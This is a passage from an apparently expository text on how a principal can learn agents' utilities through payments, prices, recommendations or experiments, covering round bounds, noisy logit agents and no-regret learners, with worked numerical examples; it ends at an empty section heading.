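With several agents, the difference in utility between two of an agent's actions depends on what the others do. The principal therefore has to measure this difference separately for each combination of the others' actions, and needs a way to get them to play each combination.

To learn one agent's utilities, the principal can promise every other agent 2 for playing one chosen action. That payment outweighs any difference in utility, so the alternatives are dominated. Under rationalizable play, if the remaining agent knows about these payments, it can work out what the others will do, even without knowing their utilities. It then faces an ordinary choice among its own actions, and the principal can run the binary search on it.

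At the bridge, the principal first pays the second driver 2 for waiting. The first driver then goes if unpaid, and the principal finds by search that this driver must be paid 0.1 to wait. Next, the principal pays the second driver 2 for going. The first driver now waits if unpaid, and must be paid 0.2 to go. Apart from the small search error, the principal's estimate of the first driver's utility function is as follows.

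| | Second driver waits | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver waits | −0.1 | 0 |
| First driver goes | 0 | −0.2 |

Each column of the estimate has a zero at its best action because the principal measures gaps only within columns. The true columns are (0.6, 0.7) and (0.2, 0), so the estimate is lower by 0.7 in the first column and 0.2 in the second. These two amounts are the hidden W_i term.

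To count the rounds, suppose agent i has m_i actions. The others then have M/m_i combinations of actions, and for each combination the principal runs m_i searches of log₂(1/ε) rounds. That makes M log₂(1/ε) rounds for each agent and

nM log₂(1/ε)

for all n agents. Zhang and colleagues state the result as O(nM log(1/ε)), where the O means that they leave out constant factors. For the ten-agent game with two actions each, M is 1,024, and a precision of 0.01 takes 71,680 rounds. The number of rounds is proportional to the number of utilities in the table, which more than doubles with every further two-action agent.

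### How many rounds any method needs

No method can do much better than going through every cell of the table. Zhang and colleagues prove this by counting how much information the principal needs and how much it can get in a round.

In each round the principal sees one of M action profiles, so after T rounds there are at most M^T possible histories. Its final estimate depends only on the history, so it can produce at most M^T different estimates. (Randomizing doesn't help, because the same count applies to each outcome of the randomization.) If more than M^T games all need different estimates, the principal must fail on at least one.

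It remains to find a large family of such games. Give every agent a utility of 0 for its first action. For each of its other actions, against each combination of the others' actions, let the utility be any multiple of 5ε between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues use multiples of 2ε, but an estimate that is accurate to within ε can misstate a gap by 2ε, so a single estimate can be acceptable for two games whose gaps differ by as much as 4ε. A spacing of 5ε rules this out and changes only a constant. At least half of each agent's actions are not its first, so the family leaves at least nM/2 utilities free, and each can take about 1/(5ε) values. The number of games is therefore at least about (1/(5ε))^(nM/2). Setting this against M^T and taking logarithms shows that T must be at least of order

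nM log(1/ε) / log M.

For a single agent with three actions and ε = 0.01, two utilities are free and each takes one of 21 values, which gives 441 games. Five rounds produce at most 3⁵ = 243 histories, too few to distinguish all 441 games, so any method needs at least six rounds. In the ten-agent game, 5,120 utilities are free. Specifying them takes about 22,500 bits, and each action profile conveys at most 10 bits, so the principal needs at least about 2,250 rounds.

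The argument does not depend on how agents choose their actions. It would hold even if the agents wanted to help and had agreed with the principal on a code for conveying their utilities through their actions, because they could still send only log M bits a round. It therefore covers equilibrium play and no-regret learning as well as best response. Payments and signals don't raise this limit, because the principal chooses them and learns nothing from them until it sees the agents' actions.

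The argument does require that the principal see only actions, because an exact probability can carry any number of bits. Suppose the three-action agent followed the logit model with a known λ of 5, and the principal could see its exact probabilities of 79.8, 17.8 and 2.4 per cent. The logarithm of the ratio of the first two is 1.5, and dividing by 5 gives the gap of 0.3 between A and B. The same calculation for the third action would give the rest of the utility function, up to a constant, from a single round.

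### Getting more than one bit from a round

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log M. In the ten-agent game, an action profile could convey up to ten bits, but binary search gets only one, because nine of the agents do what the principal pays them to do and the tenth reveals only whether its gap is above or below the payment.

For a single agent with many actions, *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2020) shows how to close the gap. It studies a seller who posts prices for m goods and a buyer who buys at most k of them, choosing those with the highest value minus price. With k = 1, this is almost the same problem as paying one agent, because the seller shifts each value by an amount of its choice and sees only which good the buyer chooses. But the buyer can also buy nothing, which gives the seller a fixed reference point, so it learns the values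 themselves and not only the differences between them.

Biased binary search puts informative prices on all the goods at once. The seller first learns the value of one reference good by ordinary binary search. It then prices every other good so that the buyer will prefer it to the reference good only if its value is near the top of its possible range, which means roughly the top 0.7 per cent when 1,000 goods are still unknown. If the buyer takes the reference good, the seller can cut 0.7 per cent off all 1,000 ranges, which gives about 10 bits of information in total. If the buyer takes another good, the range for that good shrinks to 0.7 per cent of its former width, which gives about 7 bits. Testing a single good at a price the buyer is equally likely to accept or reject would give only 1 bit.

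Zhang and Conitzer take values to be whole numbers from 0 to W and require the seller to learn them exactly, so W corresponds to 1/ε. When k is small compared with m, the method takes about

m log W / (k log(m/k)) + m/k

rounds. With 1,000 goods, k = 1 and W equal to a million, this comes to 3,000, compared with 20,000 for searching one good at a time, although the terms that the formula leaves out are not negligible at this size.

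They also prove that each term is necessary. The first follows from counting bits, as before. An example shows why the second is needed. Suppose that 999 of the goods are worth 1 and one is worth 0. Ten bits are enough to identify the worthless good, but a buyer who takes one good at a time may keep taking the cheapest. The seller then learns from each purchase only that the good bought is not the worthless one, and it can take 998 further purchases to be certain which one is. So counting bits can badly underestimate the number of rounds.

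Being able to choose the prices also matters a great deal. Zhang and Conitzer consider a seller who cannot set prices, which are drawn from a fixed distribution. To predict all but a fraction ε of future purchases, the seller needs a number of observations at least proportional to m/ε. That number now grows with 1/ε instead of log(1/ε), although the aim is to predict purchases rather than to learn exact values.

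A principal with several agents could run biased binary search on each agent in turn while paying the others 2 to keep their actions fixed. For agents with many actions, this would take about nM log(1/ε)/log m + nM rounds. At high precision the first term dominates, and it is within a factor of n of the lower bound because log M is at most n log m. To remove the factor of n, the principal would have to learn about several agents in the same round, which it can't do while it keeps the actions of all but one fixed.

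### Experiments with other tools and other aims

A principal without money can offer gambles instead. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that moves among d states and gets a fixed reward for arriving in each. The experimenter decides where every action leads, then sees the agent's whole policy, meaning the action it would take in every state. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent choose within each pair, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter uses binary search to find the odds at which the agent switches.

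If A, B and C were states worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the agent would prefer the gamble to B once its chance of A exceeded 4/7. The experimenter would learn that B's reward lies four sevenths of the way from C's to A's, but not that A's and C's differ by 0.7. Amin and Singh show that O(log(d/ε)) experiments are enough to learn all the rewards up to a positive scale factor and a constant. This is far fewer than the m log(1/ε) rounds needed with payments, but each experiment reveals the agent's choice in all d states, which is up to d bits when the agent has two actions. Experiments also can never rule out that the rewards are constant, whereas a single refused payment can, because an indifferent agent would switch actions for any positive amount.

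Amin and Singh think it is unrealistic to assume that an experimenter can change the agent's environment at will. When the experimenter can choose only from a fixed set of environments, their method picks the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of reward functions. This greedy rule does almost as well as the best possible plan of B experiments if it can run more than B by a logarithmic factor. They tested the approach on 10-by-10 mazes in which the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best single-maze method misestimated the value of at least one square by more than 5.

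In other work, the principal uses payments to get a particular behaviour and learns only as much about the agent as that requires. In policy teaching, the principal attaches limited payments to states so that the agent will follow a specified policy. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) describes a method in which the principal guesses a reward function that fits everything the agent has done so far, then offers payments that would produce the target policy if the guess were right. If the agent does something else, its response rules out the guess and other reward functions too. The process stops when the agent follows the target policy, even if the guess is still wrong, or when no remaining reward function would allow the principal to succeed within its budget.

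The number of rounds depends on how the principal guesses. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions under which it is logarithmic, and a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves this with probability as close to 1 as desired. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, by the same three authors, explains the mechanism in a more general setting. If the principal always guesses the centre of mass of the region of parameter values not yet ruled out, and that region stays convex, each wrong guess removes at least 1/e of its volume, or about 37 per cent. With d unknown parameters, each in a range of width R, the number of guesses is then at most proportional to d log(R/ε), where ε is a safety margin. The target behaviour has to survive small errors in the parameters, so the method may miss a solution that works only for exactly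 the right values.

In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) study a principal that wants to make a profit. Each of the agent's m actions earns the principal a random reward with an unknown average, and the principal keeps this reward minus whatever it pays. The principal begins with the same binary search as Zhang and colleagues, using log₂ T rounds for each action if the game lasts T rounds. It then adds 1/T to each estimated payment to avoid ties, and uses a standard algorithm in the remaining rounds to find the most profitable action by trial and error. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the search takes only 42 rounds, and the principal overpays by at most 0.0002 in each round after that. The principal's total loss, compared with knowing everything from the start, is of order √(mT log T), and nearly all of it comes from learning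 about its own rewards rather than about what the agent wants.

The methods compare as follows, with constant factors left out and m standing for the number of actions or goods.

| Method | What the principal controls | What it sees each round | What it wants | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Payments to n agents | One action per agent | All utilities, up to strategic equivalence | nM log(1/ε) |
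| Zhang and Conitzer | Prices of m goods | Up to k purchases | Exact values from 0 to W | m log W / (k log(m/k)) + m/k |
| Amin and Singh | Where each action leads | A choice in each of d states | Rewards, up to scale and a constant | log(d/ε) |
| Zhang, Parkes and Chen | Limited payments attached to states | The agent's whole policy | One target policy | Logarithmic, under conditions |
| Scheid and colleagues | A payment for one action | One action and the principal's own reward | Profit over T rounds | m log T for the search |

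All five methods rely on an agent that has fixed preferences and acts on them without error. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) relaxes this assumption for the profit-seeking principal. Its agent doesn't know its own rewards. It usually chooses the action for which the average reward so far plus the promised payment is highest, but occasionally tries another. The payment needed to alter its choice therefore changes while the principal is searching for it.

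## Agents whose responses are noisy

Noise can make an agent's utility function harder or easier to learn. A single mistake can ruin a binary search. But without payments, an agent that never errs always takes its best action, so its choices don't reveal how much worse the other actions are. A noisy agent sometimes takes those other actions, and how often it does depends on how much worse they are. Whether noise helps the principal depends on what other ways the principal has to learn about those actions, and on how the agent errs when it is nearly indifferent.

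### Errors near the switching point

Suppose that in the payment search for B's gap the agent takes the wrong action one time in ten, whatever the payment. The principal should then reweight the interval after each response instead of discarding half of it. It starts with the weight spread evenly and always tests the payment that has half the weight on each side. After each response it multiplies the weight on the side the response favours by 1.8 and the weight on the other side by 0.2. Each response carries 0.53 bits instead of 1, so the search takes about twice as long, plus some extra rounds to reach the desired confidence. The number of rounds still grows only with log(1/ε). Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, trace this result to work by Burnashev and Zigangirov from 1974.

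A logit agent errs more often when its options are closer in value. Suppose it chooses between A and B, values A by 0.3 more, and has λ = 5. If the principal promises 0.3 for B, the agent takes B half the time. If the principal promises 0.31, the agent takes B 51.2 per cent of the time. The principal needs about 1,600 rounds at one payment to bring the standard error of the observed frequency down to the difference between these two rates, and four times as many for each halving of ε.

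Toxicologists have the same problem when they look for the dose that kills half of a population, because doses close to the right one give nearly the same death rate. Karp and Kleinberg showed in 2007 that finding such a point among N candidates takes on the order of (log N)/ε² trials, where ε is the permitted error in the probability. Gretta and Price worked out the best constant factor in this bound. Near the switching point, a logit agent's choice probability is almost linear in the payment, so a small error in the probability means a proportional error in the payment. The number of extra trials that noise requires therefore depends less on how often the agent errs than on whether its choice frequencies jump at the switching point or change gradually.

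### Learning from recommendations

Alanqary and colleagues study agents who receive recommendations instead of payments. Such an agent takes each action that is at least as good as the recommended one with probability proportional to exp(β × expected gain), where β plays the role of λ, and never takes a worse one. An action's frequency therefore jumps from zero to well above zero when the action goes from slightly worse than the recommended one to slightly better. The principal can use this jump to run a binary search without knowing β, because the search uses only the list of actions that appear.

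The algorithm has three stages.

1. The principal finds the signs of the utility differences. It recommends one fixed combination of actions to the other agents, and recommends each of agent i's actions equally often. If the agent sometimes switches from a to b, then b is at least as good as a against that combination. The principal repeats this for every combination.
2. It finds ratios. For each pair of actions, it searches for the mixture of two combinations at which gain and loss cancel, and repeats this until it has related all the combinations to each other.
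3. It finds common scales. The second stage gives the gains for each pair of actions in a unit of their own. Because gains must add up, the principal can solve a system of linear equations for the units.

The two four-action games that cannot be distinguished by observing best responses illustrate the last stage. In the first game, the second stage shows that moving from a1 to a2 gains s against b1 and loses 0.5s against b2, where s is unknown. Moving from a2 to a3 gains t and loses t, and moving from a1 to a3 gains r and loses 0.7r, where t and r are also unknown. The first two moves add up to the third, so r = s + t and 0.7r = 0.5s + t. This gives s = 1.5t, which matches the true gains of 3 and 2. In the second game, the loss from a1 to a3 is 0.83r instead of 0.7r, and the same calculation gives s = 0.5t.

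Alanqary and colleagues prove that the whole procedure takes

O(nmM log(1/ε))

recommendation mechanisms, each of which is one announced probability distribution over action profiles. Besides the conditions that make the game identifiable at all, they assume that every utility difference between two of an agent's actions lies between c and C in size, with c above zero. The ratios then cannot exceed C/c, which gives the binary search a finite range and keeps errors from growing when the principal combines its results. The assumption excludes an agent that is indifferent between two actions in even one cell of the table.

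The bound is m times larger than the one for payments because the principal searches every pair of actions. It seems the principal could avoid this by comparing every action with the same two, which would take only 2m − 3 pairs for an agent with m actions. In a generic game, the sums would still relate all the scales to one another.

A mechanism is also not the same as a round. The principal has to repeat each one until it is confident that an action it has not seen will never appear. For a failure probability of δ, at most

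m_i e^(βC) ln(1/δ)

repetitions are enough. With four actions, C = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 2,700 repetitions at β = 5 and 400,000 at β = 10. As β grows, the agent comes closer to best response, and the principal loses the information that the method relies on.

The exponential factor comes from actions other than the two being compared. An agent with only two actions takes a deviation that is at least as good as the recommended action with probability at least one half, however large β is, so seven repetitions bring the chance of missing it below 1 per cent. An agent with more actions can spend nearly all its rounds on one that is much better than the two being compared. Suppose that in the first four-action game, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the principal recommends a1 and sets the probability of b1 at 0.43. The agent then takes a3 about 31 per cent of the time at β = 10, 3 per cent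 at β = 100, and once in 1,100 rounds at β = 200.

If the principal only wants agents to follow its recommendations, it doesn't need to learn the game. Alanqary and colleagues measure the principal's loss by the agents' expected gain from deviating, and give an algorithm whose total loss over T rounds is O(nM log T). The principal keeps a set of games consistent with past behaviour, picks a game near the centre of this set, and recommends actions from one of that game's correlated equilibria. If every agent follows its recommendation, the principal's loss is zero. If an agent deviates, the deviation would not raise its expected utility in the assumed game but does raise it, or at least doesn't lower it, in the true game. The principal can therefore discard the part of the set that contains the assumed game. The algorithm also works when agents best respond, even though the principal then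 cannot identify the game.

Both algorithms depend heavily on the assumption that agents never choose an action worse than the recommended one, but an ordinary logit agent sometimes does. The principal would then record a worse action as a better one in the first algorithm, and could discard the true game in the second. Alanqary and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an agent treats the recommendation as a reference point and considers only actions that improve on it. That seems plausible for a driver who uses a route planner and occasionally spots a shortcut, but less so for one who misjudges the shortcut.

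### Reading gaps from choice frequencies

Wu and colleagues study a follower who responds to a leader by the ordinary logit rule. They give an example in which it is dangerous to assume that the follower responds without noise. Each cell of the table shows the leader's utility, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
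| Leader plays down | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

An exact follower always plays right, so the leader plays down and earns 1.1, but can't learn from the follower's choices how much it prefers right to left. A logit follower with λ = 7.6, a value that Wu and colleagues take from experiments with people, plays left about 32 per cent of the time. The leader then loses about 31 per round by playing down and would gain about 32 by playing up. A leader that knows λ can also infer from the 32 per cent that the follower's utility is 0.1 higher for right than for left.

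If the leader has k actions and could see the follower's exact probabilities, k observations would be enough to recover all the follower's utilities, up to a term that depends only on the leader's action. The leader plays each of its actions once and reads off one row of the table each time, however many actions the follower has. In practice the leader sees one sampled action per round. Wu and colleagues show that a follower with m actions then requires a number of rounds of order

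k log(km/δ) / (ρε²)

to bring the average error in its utilities down to ε/λ with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower takes any action during the learning. They assume that the leader knows λ. By comparison, the known methods for learning a leader's best strategy from exact responses can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

The factor 1/(ρε²) is the number of samples needed to estimate a probability of ρ with a relative error of ε. Taking logarithms turns this relative error into an absolute one, and dividing by λ converts it to an error in utility. Wu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for estimating the choice probabilities this accurately. The bound does not rule out learning the utilities themselves from fewer samples.

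A higher precision λ helps estimation by turning a given gap in utility into a larger difference in how often the agent chooses each action, but it also hurts by making the worse actions rarer. The next table gives the number of rounds needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.01, first when the agent is unpaid and then when the principal promises 0.3 for the worse action. The agent has two actions, the gap between them is 0.3, and λ is known.

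| λ | Unpaid agent takes the worse action | Rounds, unpaid | Rounds, paid 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 40,900 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 18% | 2,700 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 8% | 2,000 | 625 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 10,100 | 100 |
| 40 | 0.0006% | 1,020,000 | 25 |

A moderate amount of noise is best when the principal can only watch the agent. In this example the best λ is about 8, within the range of 4 to 16 that Wu and colleagues report from experiments. If the principal can pay the agent, less noise is always better, because the payment makes the agent nearly indifferent. Both actions then appear often, and a more precise agent reacts more strongly to any remaining difference. The principal does not know the right payment in advance, but a rough search finds it easily when λ is high.

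A leader that cannot pay the follower can sometimes make it nearly indifferent between actions by changing the leader's strategy. When the follower's choices are concentrated on one action, a variant of Wu and colleagues' method replaces the leader's pure strategy with an even mixture of that strategy and a random one. This would not help in their example, where right is better than left for the follower by 0.1 whatever the leader does.

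### When the principal has the wrong model of the noise

The benefit from noise depends on knowing its form. Suppose the agent with utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for actions A, B and C takes A 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks B or C at random, so that each appears 5 per cent of the time. A principal that assumed a logit agent with λ = 5 would conclude that B and C are both 0.58 worse than A, when the true gaps are 0.3 and 0.7. More data would increase its confidence in these wrong estimates.

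*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studies an observer who infers a person's rewards from their behaviour. It proves that a logit chooser can reveal arbitrarily more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one if the observer knows how the person chooses. Systematic errors can also be informative. For example, a far-sighted driver may merge and stay in lane whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake. But in the paper's simulations, an observer that mistook systematic errors for random noise could make worse estimates than one that ignored the behaviour.

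Payments give some protection against this. The principal can raise the payment for B until the agent takes A and B equally often, which happens at 0.3 for the logit agent. The agent that errs at random also switches from mostly A to mostly B at 0.3. The principal therefore gets the right gap in both cases without knowing λ or the form of the noise, provided the agent takes the better action more often. An agent biased towards A, for example by habit, would violate this condition, and the principal would count the bias as part of A's utility.

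### Actions on a continuous scale

*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) extends quantal response to decisions about how much to do. The follower's chance of choosing near any given point falls exponentially with its cost there. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, study several agents at once. Each agent picks a number from an interval, and the agents reach an exact Nash equilibrium in every round, so the noise lies outside their choices. The principal announces a linear incentive for each agent, which charges or pays a fixed rate p_i per unit of its action x_i, plus a constant. Unlike the payments considered so far, these incentives can be taxes.

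At an equilibrium inside the intervals, each agent's marginal cost and incentive rate sum to zero. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that marginal costs are polynomials in everyone's actions with unknown coefficients, so every such equilibrium gives one linear equation per agent in those coefficients. They also assume that costs curve strongly enough for each incentive to produce exactly one equilibrium. As before, the principal can learn nothing about the part of an agent's cost that its own action does not affect.

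Suppose a household can use x units of power, where x is between 0 and 1, and its marginal cost, net of the benefit, is 2x − 1.6. At a price of p it uses 0.8 − p/2 units. It uses 0.8 units when power is free and 0.6 when the price is 0.4, and these two observations determine both coefficients exactly. With D coefficients per agent, D suitably different equilibria are enough. Without noise, then, greater precision doesn't require more rounds. The lower bound of nM log(1/ε)/log M doesn't apply, because it holds only when agents choose from a finite list.

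In the basic version of the model, the household responds to the true price, but whoever estimates its costs, perhaps a separate statistical agency, sees the price with a random error. The estimator fits the coefficients by least squares. It discards responses at the ends of the interval of possible responses, since a household that uses no power at one price would also use none at any higher price. The error after N informative observations is of order 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors, so a precision of ε takes about 1/ε² observations.

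The principal also wants to bring the agents to a target outcome, which can conflict with learning their costs. If it always uses the incentive that is best under its current estimate, the agents stay close to one point, and it learns little about their costs elsewhere. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore have the principal alternate between probing with random incentives and using its current estimate. It probes whenever the information it has collected after t rounds is below t^γ log t, where 1/2 ≤ γ < 1, and it updates its estimate only after probes.

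The squared error then falls as t^(−γ), and the principal's total squared loss relative to the target grows as t^γ log t. At γ = 1/2, which gives the smallest loss, the error itself falls only as t^(−1/4). Reaching precision ε then takes about 1/ε⁴ rounds, but only about 1/ε² of them are probes, again up to logarithmic factors. Probing in every round would reduce the total to about 1/ε² rounds, but the principal would never steer the agents to the target.

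Noise in the responses themselves is harder to deal with. Suppose the household reacts to the price plus a random disturbance whose variance is a quarter of that of the probing prices. If the household stays away from the ends of its range, least squares estimates the coefficient of x as 1.6 instead of 2, however long the principal observes. The estimate is biased because the disturbance affects the household's consumption and is also part of the error in the equation.

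Vasileiou and colleagues remove it by sending each probe three times. They pair the price and consumption from the first trial with the consumption from the second, whose disturbance is independent. They use the third to decide whether the response was far enough from the ends of the range. This gives the same rates as before if the disturbances are bounded and the range is wide enough.

In both versions, the rate of 1/ε² comes from averaging out noise, since the agents reach their equilibrium immediately. Yorulmaz and Başar attribute about the same rate to Zhang and colleagues' method for no-regret agents, but there it comes from the regret the agents are allowed. An agent whose total regret over T rounds may reach √T can pass up a gain of ε in every round until T exceeds 1/ε², even if it behaves deterministically.

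## A single agent that learns from experience

An agent that learns from experience judges its actions by what they have earned over many rounds, so old payments still influence it after the principal has withdrawn them. Binary search fails against such an agent because the search treats each choice as a response to the current payment. Zhang and colleagues found a different method that works for every no-regret agent. The number of rounds it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε), and they proved that no other method can do fundamentally better.

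### Why binary search fails

Suppose the agent whose actions A, B and C are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. The principal searches for B's gap, which is 0.3, and keeps each payment in place for N rounds to give the agent time to adjust. B's lead is how much more B would have earned in total than A.

| Stage | Promised for B | B's lead at the end | Agent mostly plays | B's gap seems to lie between |
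|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2N | B | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15N | B | 0 and 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.025N | B | 0 and 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | −0.2625N | A | 0.0625 and 0.125 |

In the second stage A is better than B by 0.05 a round, but B built up such a large lead in the first stage that the agent never switches. From the fourth stage on the agent always plays A, so the search ends with an estimate of 0.125. Longer stages don't help, because the leads grow in proportion to N. The agent still has low regret over the first two stages, because B is the best single action over that period and the agent plays it almost throughout. Multiplicative weights behaves nearly the same way when the stages are long.

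An agent that adapts faster causes a different problem. Suppose the principal promises 0.5 for B for 300 rounds and then nothing for 300 rounds, and the agent switches from B to A as soon as the payment stops. It earns 600. Playing only A would have earned 540 and only B 510, so its regret is −60. It could now play B unpaid for 200 rounds, losing 0.3 a round, before its regret rose above zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that, in general, an agent with a regret of −K against every action can do anything for the next K rounds without its regret becoming positive, if a mistake loses at most 1 a round.

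Some common algorithms can't build up much negative regret. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* (Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2021) studies how far below zero a learner's regret can fall. With a constant learning rate, the regret of multiplicative weights is never negative. With the usual decreasing rate, its regret over T rounds with m actions never falls below −½√(T log m), which is about −52 for 10,000 rounds and three actions if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Learners designed to keep up when the best action changes can go much further below zero. Negative regret is therefore mainly a problem with these fast learners. A method for all no-regret agents has to handle both that and the long memory of multiplicative weights, shown in the table.

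### Making all actions equally attractive

Zhang and colleagues treat the interaction as a zero-sum game in which the principal chooses payments to minimize the agent's total reward, including those payments. The game is only a way to find the payments that reveal the agent's utilities, and the principal has no real interest in keeping the agent's reward low.

The rules fix the total that the principal promises in each round, so that it can't promise nothing. With m actions, each payment must lie between 0 and 2 and the payments must add up to m, so the average promise is 1. Subtracting the agent's average utility from each of its utilities also helps, and changes nothing the principal could observe. The average of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 is 0.567, so the centred utilities are 0.333, 0.033 and −0.367. From here on, u stands for the centred utilities.

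If the principal pays 1 − u_a for each action a, every action earns the agent 1. In the example these payments are 0.667, 0.967 and 1.367. The principal can't push the agent's reward any lower, because an agent that picks actions uniformly at random earns 1 on average under any allowed payments. So 1 − u is an optimal strategy for the principal, and it reveals the utilities up to a constant.

Payments that are nearly optimal must also be close to 1 − u. Suppose that under payments p no action earns the agent more than 1 + δ, and let

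z_a = u_a + p_a − 1

be the amount by which action a earns more than 1. The centred utilities sum to 0 and the payments sum to m, so the z_a sum to 0. None of them exceeds δ, so the other m − 1 actions together can offset a shortfall of at most (m − 1)δ. Hence

|p_a − (1 − u_a)| ≤ (m − 1)δ for every action a.

For example, if there are three actions and none earns more than 1.01, each payment is within 0.02 of its ideal value. In an approximate equilibrium, neither side can gain more than γ by changing its strategy. The principal could hold the agent's earnings to 1 by paying 1 − u, so the agent earns at most 1 + γ. No action can then earn more than 1 + 2γ, so the bound holds with δ = 2γ.

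### Lowering the payment for whatever the agent plays

The principal still has to find these payments without knowing u. It starts by promising 1 for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent just played by a small step η, then projects the vector of payments onto the allowed set, meaning it moves to the nearest point in that set. As long as no payment would leave the range from 0 to 2, the projection adds η/m to every payment.

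This is gradient descent on the principal's cost in the zero-sum game. When the agent plays a, that cost is u_a + p_a, so raising p_a raises the cost by the same amount, and changing any other payment has no effect. The gradient doesn't depend on u_a, so the principal only needs to see which action the agent played.

The next table shows the method with a step of 0.12, so the payment for the action just played falls by 0.08 and the payments for the other two rise by 0.04 each. For simplicity, the example has the agent best-respond in every round. The rewards use the original utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

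| Round | Payments for A, B, C | Rewards for A, B, C | Agent plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.90, 1.60, 1.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.92, 1.04, 1.04 | 1.82, 1.64, 1.24 | A |
| 3 | 0.84, 1.08, 1.08 | 1.74, 1.68, 1.28 | A |
| 4 | 0.76, 1.12, 1.12 | 1.66, 1.72, 1.32 | B |
| … | | | |
| 9 | 0.72, 0.96, 1.32 | 1.62, 1.56, 1.52 | A |
| 10 | 0.64, 1.00, 1.36 | 1.54, 1.60, 1.56 | B |
| 11 | 0.68, 0.92, 1.40 | 1.58, 1.52, 1.60 | C |
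| 12 | 0.72, 0.96, 1.32 | 1.62, 1.56, 1.52 | A |

From round 9 on, the payments repeat every three rounds. Over a cycle, the average payments for A, B and C are 0.68, 0.96 and 1.36, close to the ideal 0.667, 0.967 and 1.367. The principal negates these averages to estimate the utilities, which gives gaps of 0.28 between A and B and 0.40 between B and C. The true gaps are 0.3 and 0.4, and a smaller step would bring the estimates closer to them.

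A no-regret agent may not settle into such a neat cycle, and the payments in any single round may be far from 1 − u. The proof concerns only the average of the payments, and it combines a guarantee about the principal's updates with the assumption about the agent's regret.

1. With a step of η = √(m/T), the standard analysis of gradient descent shows that the principal's total cost over T rounds is at most √(mT) more than with any fixed allowed payments. Fixed payments of 1 − u would cost exactly T, so the agent earns at most T + √(mT).
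2. The agent's regret is at most C√T, so no single action played throughout would have earned more than T + (√m + C)√T.
3. Dividing by T shows that under the average payments no action earns more than 1 + δ, where δ = (√m + C)/√T.
4. By the bound on near-optimal payments, every average payment is within (m − 1)δ of 1 − u_a.

The error is therefore at most ε once

T ≥ (m − 1)² (√m + C)² / ε².

This bound comes to about 299,000 rounds with three actions, C = 1 and ε = 0.01. Without constant factors, it is the bound of O((m³ + C²m²)/ε²) rounds that Zhang and colleagues state. The step depends only on m and T, so the principal can run the method without knowing C. But the principal needs C, or an upper bound on it, to tell when the estimate is accurate enough.

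The method also stops the agent from building up much negative regret. In every round the average reward across the actions is 1, so the best single action earns at least T over the whole interaction. The agent earns at most T + √(mT), so its regret can't be below −√(mT). In the earlier example, the agent could build up much more negative regret because the principal offered it large gains for switching at the right time.

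### Why 1/ε² rounds are necessary

Zhang and colleagues prove that learning an agent's utilities to precision ε takes at least C²/(4ε²) rounds in the worst case. Their proof considers an agent that acts on slightly wrong utilities. Its mistakes lose so little utility that its regret stays within the permitted C√T, and it behaves exactly like an agent with different true utilities.

In a simple version of the argument, the agent always best-responds as if A, B and C were worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose B is really worth d more or d less than 0.6. The agent then sometimes picks the wrong action, but only when the right one is better by at most d. Its regret over T rounds is therefore at most dT, which is within the limit if d = C/√T.

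The principal sees the same behaviour in both cases, whatever payments and signals it uses, so it must give the same estimate. The true gap between A and B is 0.3 − d in one case and 0.3 + d in the other. An estimate accurate to within ε can misstate a gap by at most 2ε, so no estimate is this accurate in both cases if d is greater than 2ε. Since d = C/√T, this happens whenever T is less than C²/(4ε²).

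With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the principal needs at least 2,500 rounds. If it had only 1,600, d would be 0.025, and the gap between A and B could be 0.275 or 0.325. An accurate enough estimate of the gap would have to be at most 0.295 in the first case and at least 0.305 in the second.

The table compares this with binary search on an agent that best-responds exactly. The agent has three actions, and C = 1 where it applies.

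| Precision ε | Exact agent, rounds used by binary search | No-regret agent, rounds needed in the worst case | No-regret agent, rounds that are always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | at least 25 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 21 | at least 2,500 | 299,000 |
| 0.001 | 30 | at least 250,000 | 30 million |

Each additional decimal place requires about three more rounds per action with an exact agent, but 100 times as many rounds with a worst-case no-regret agent. The last two columns still differ by a factor of about 120. Part of this factor comes from the number of actions, which does not affect the C²/(4ε²) bound. The bit-counting bound applies here too, but it only grows roughly in proportion to m.

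### Binary search in batches

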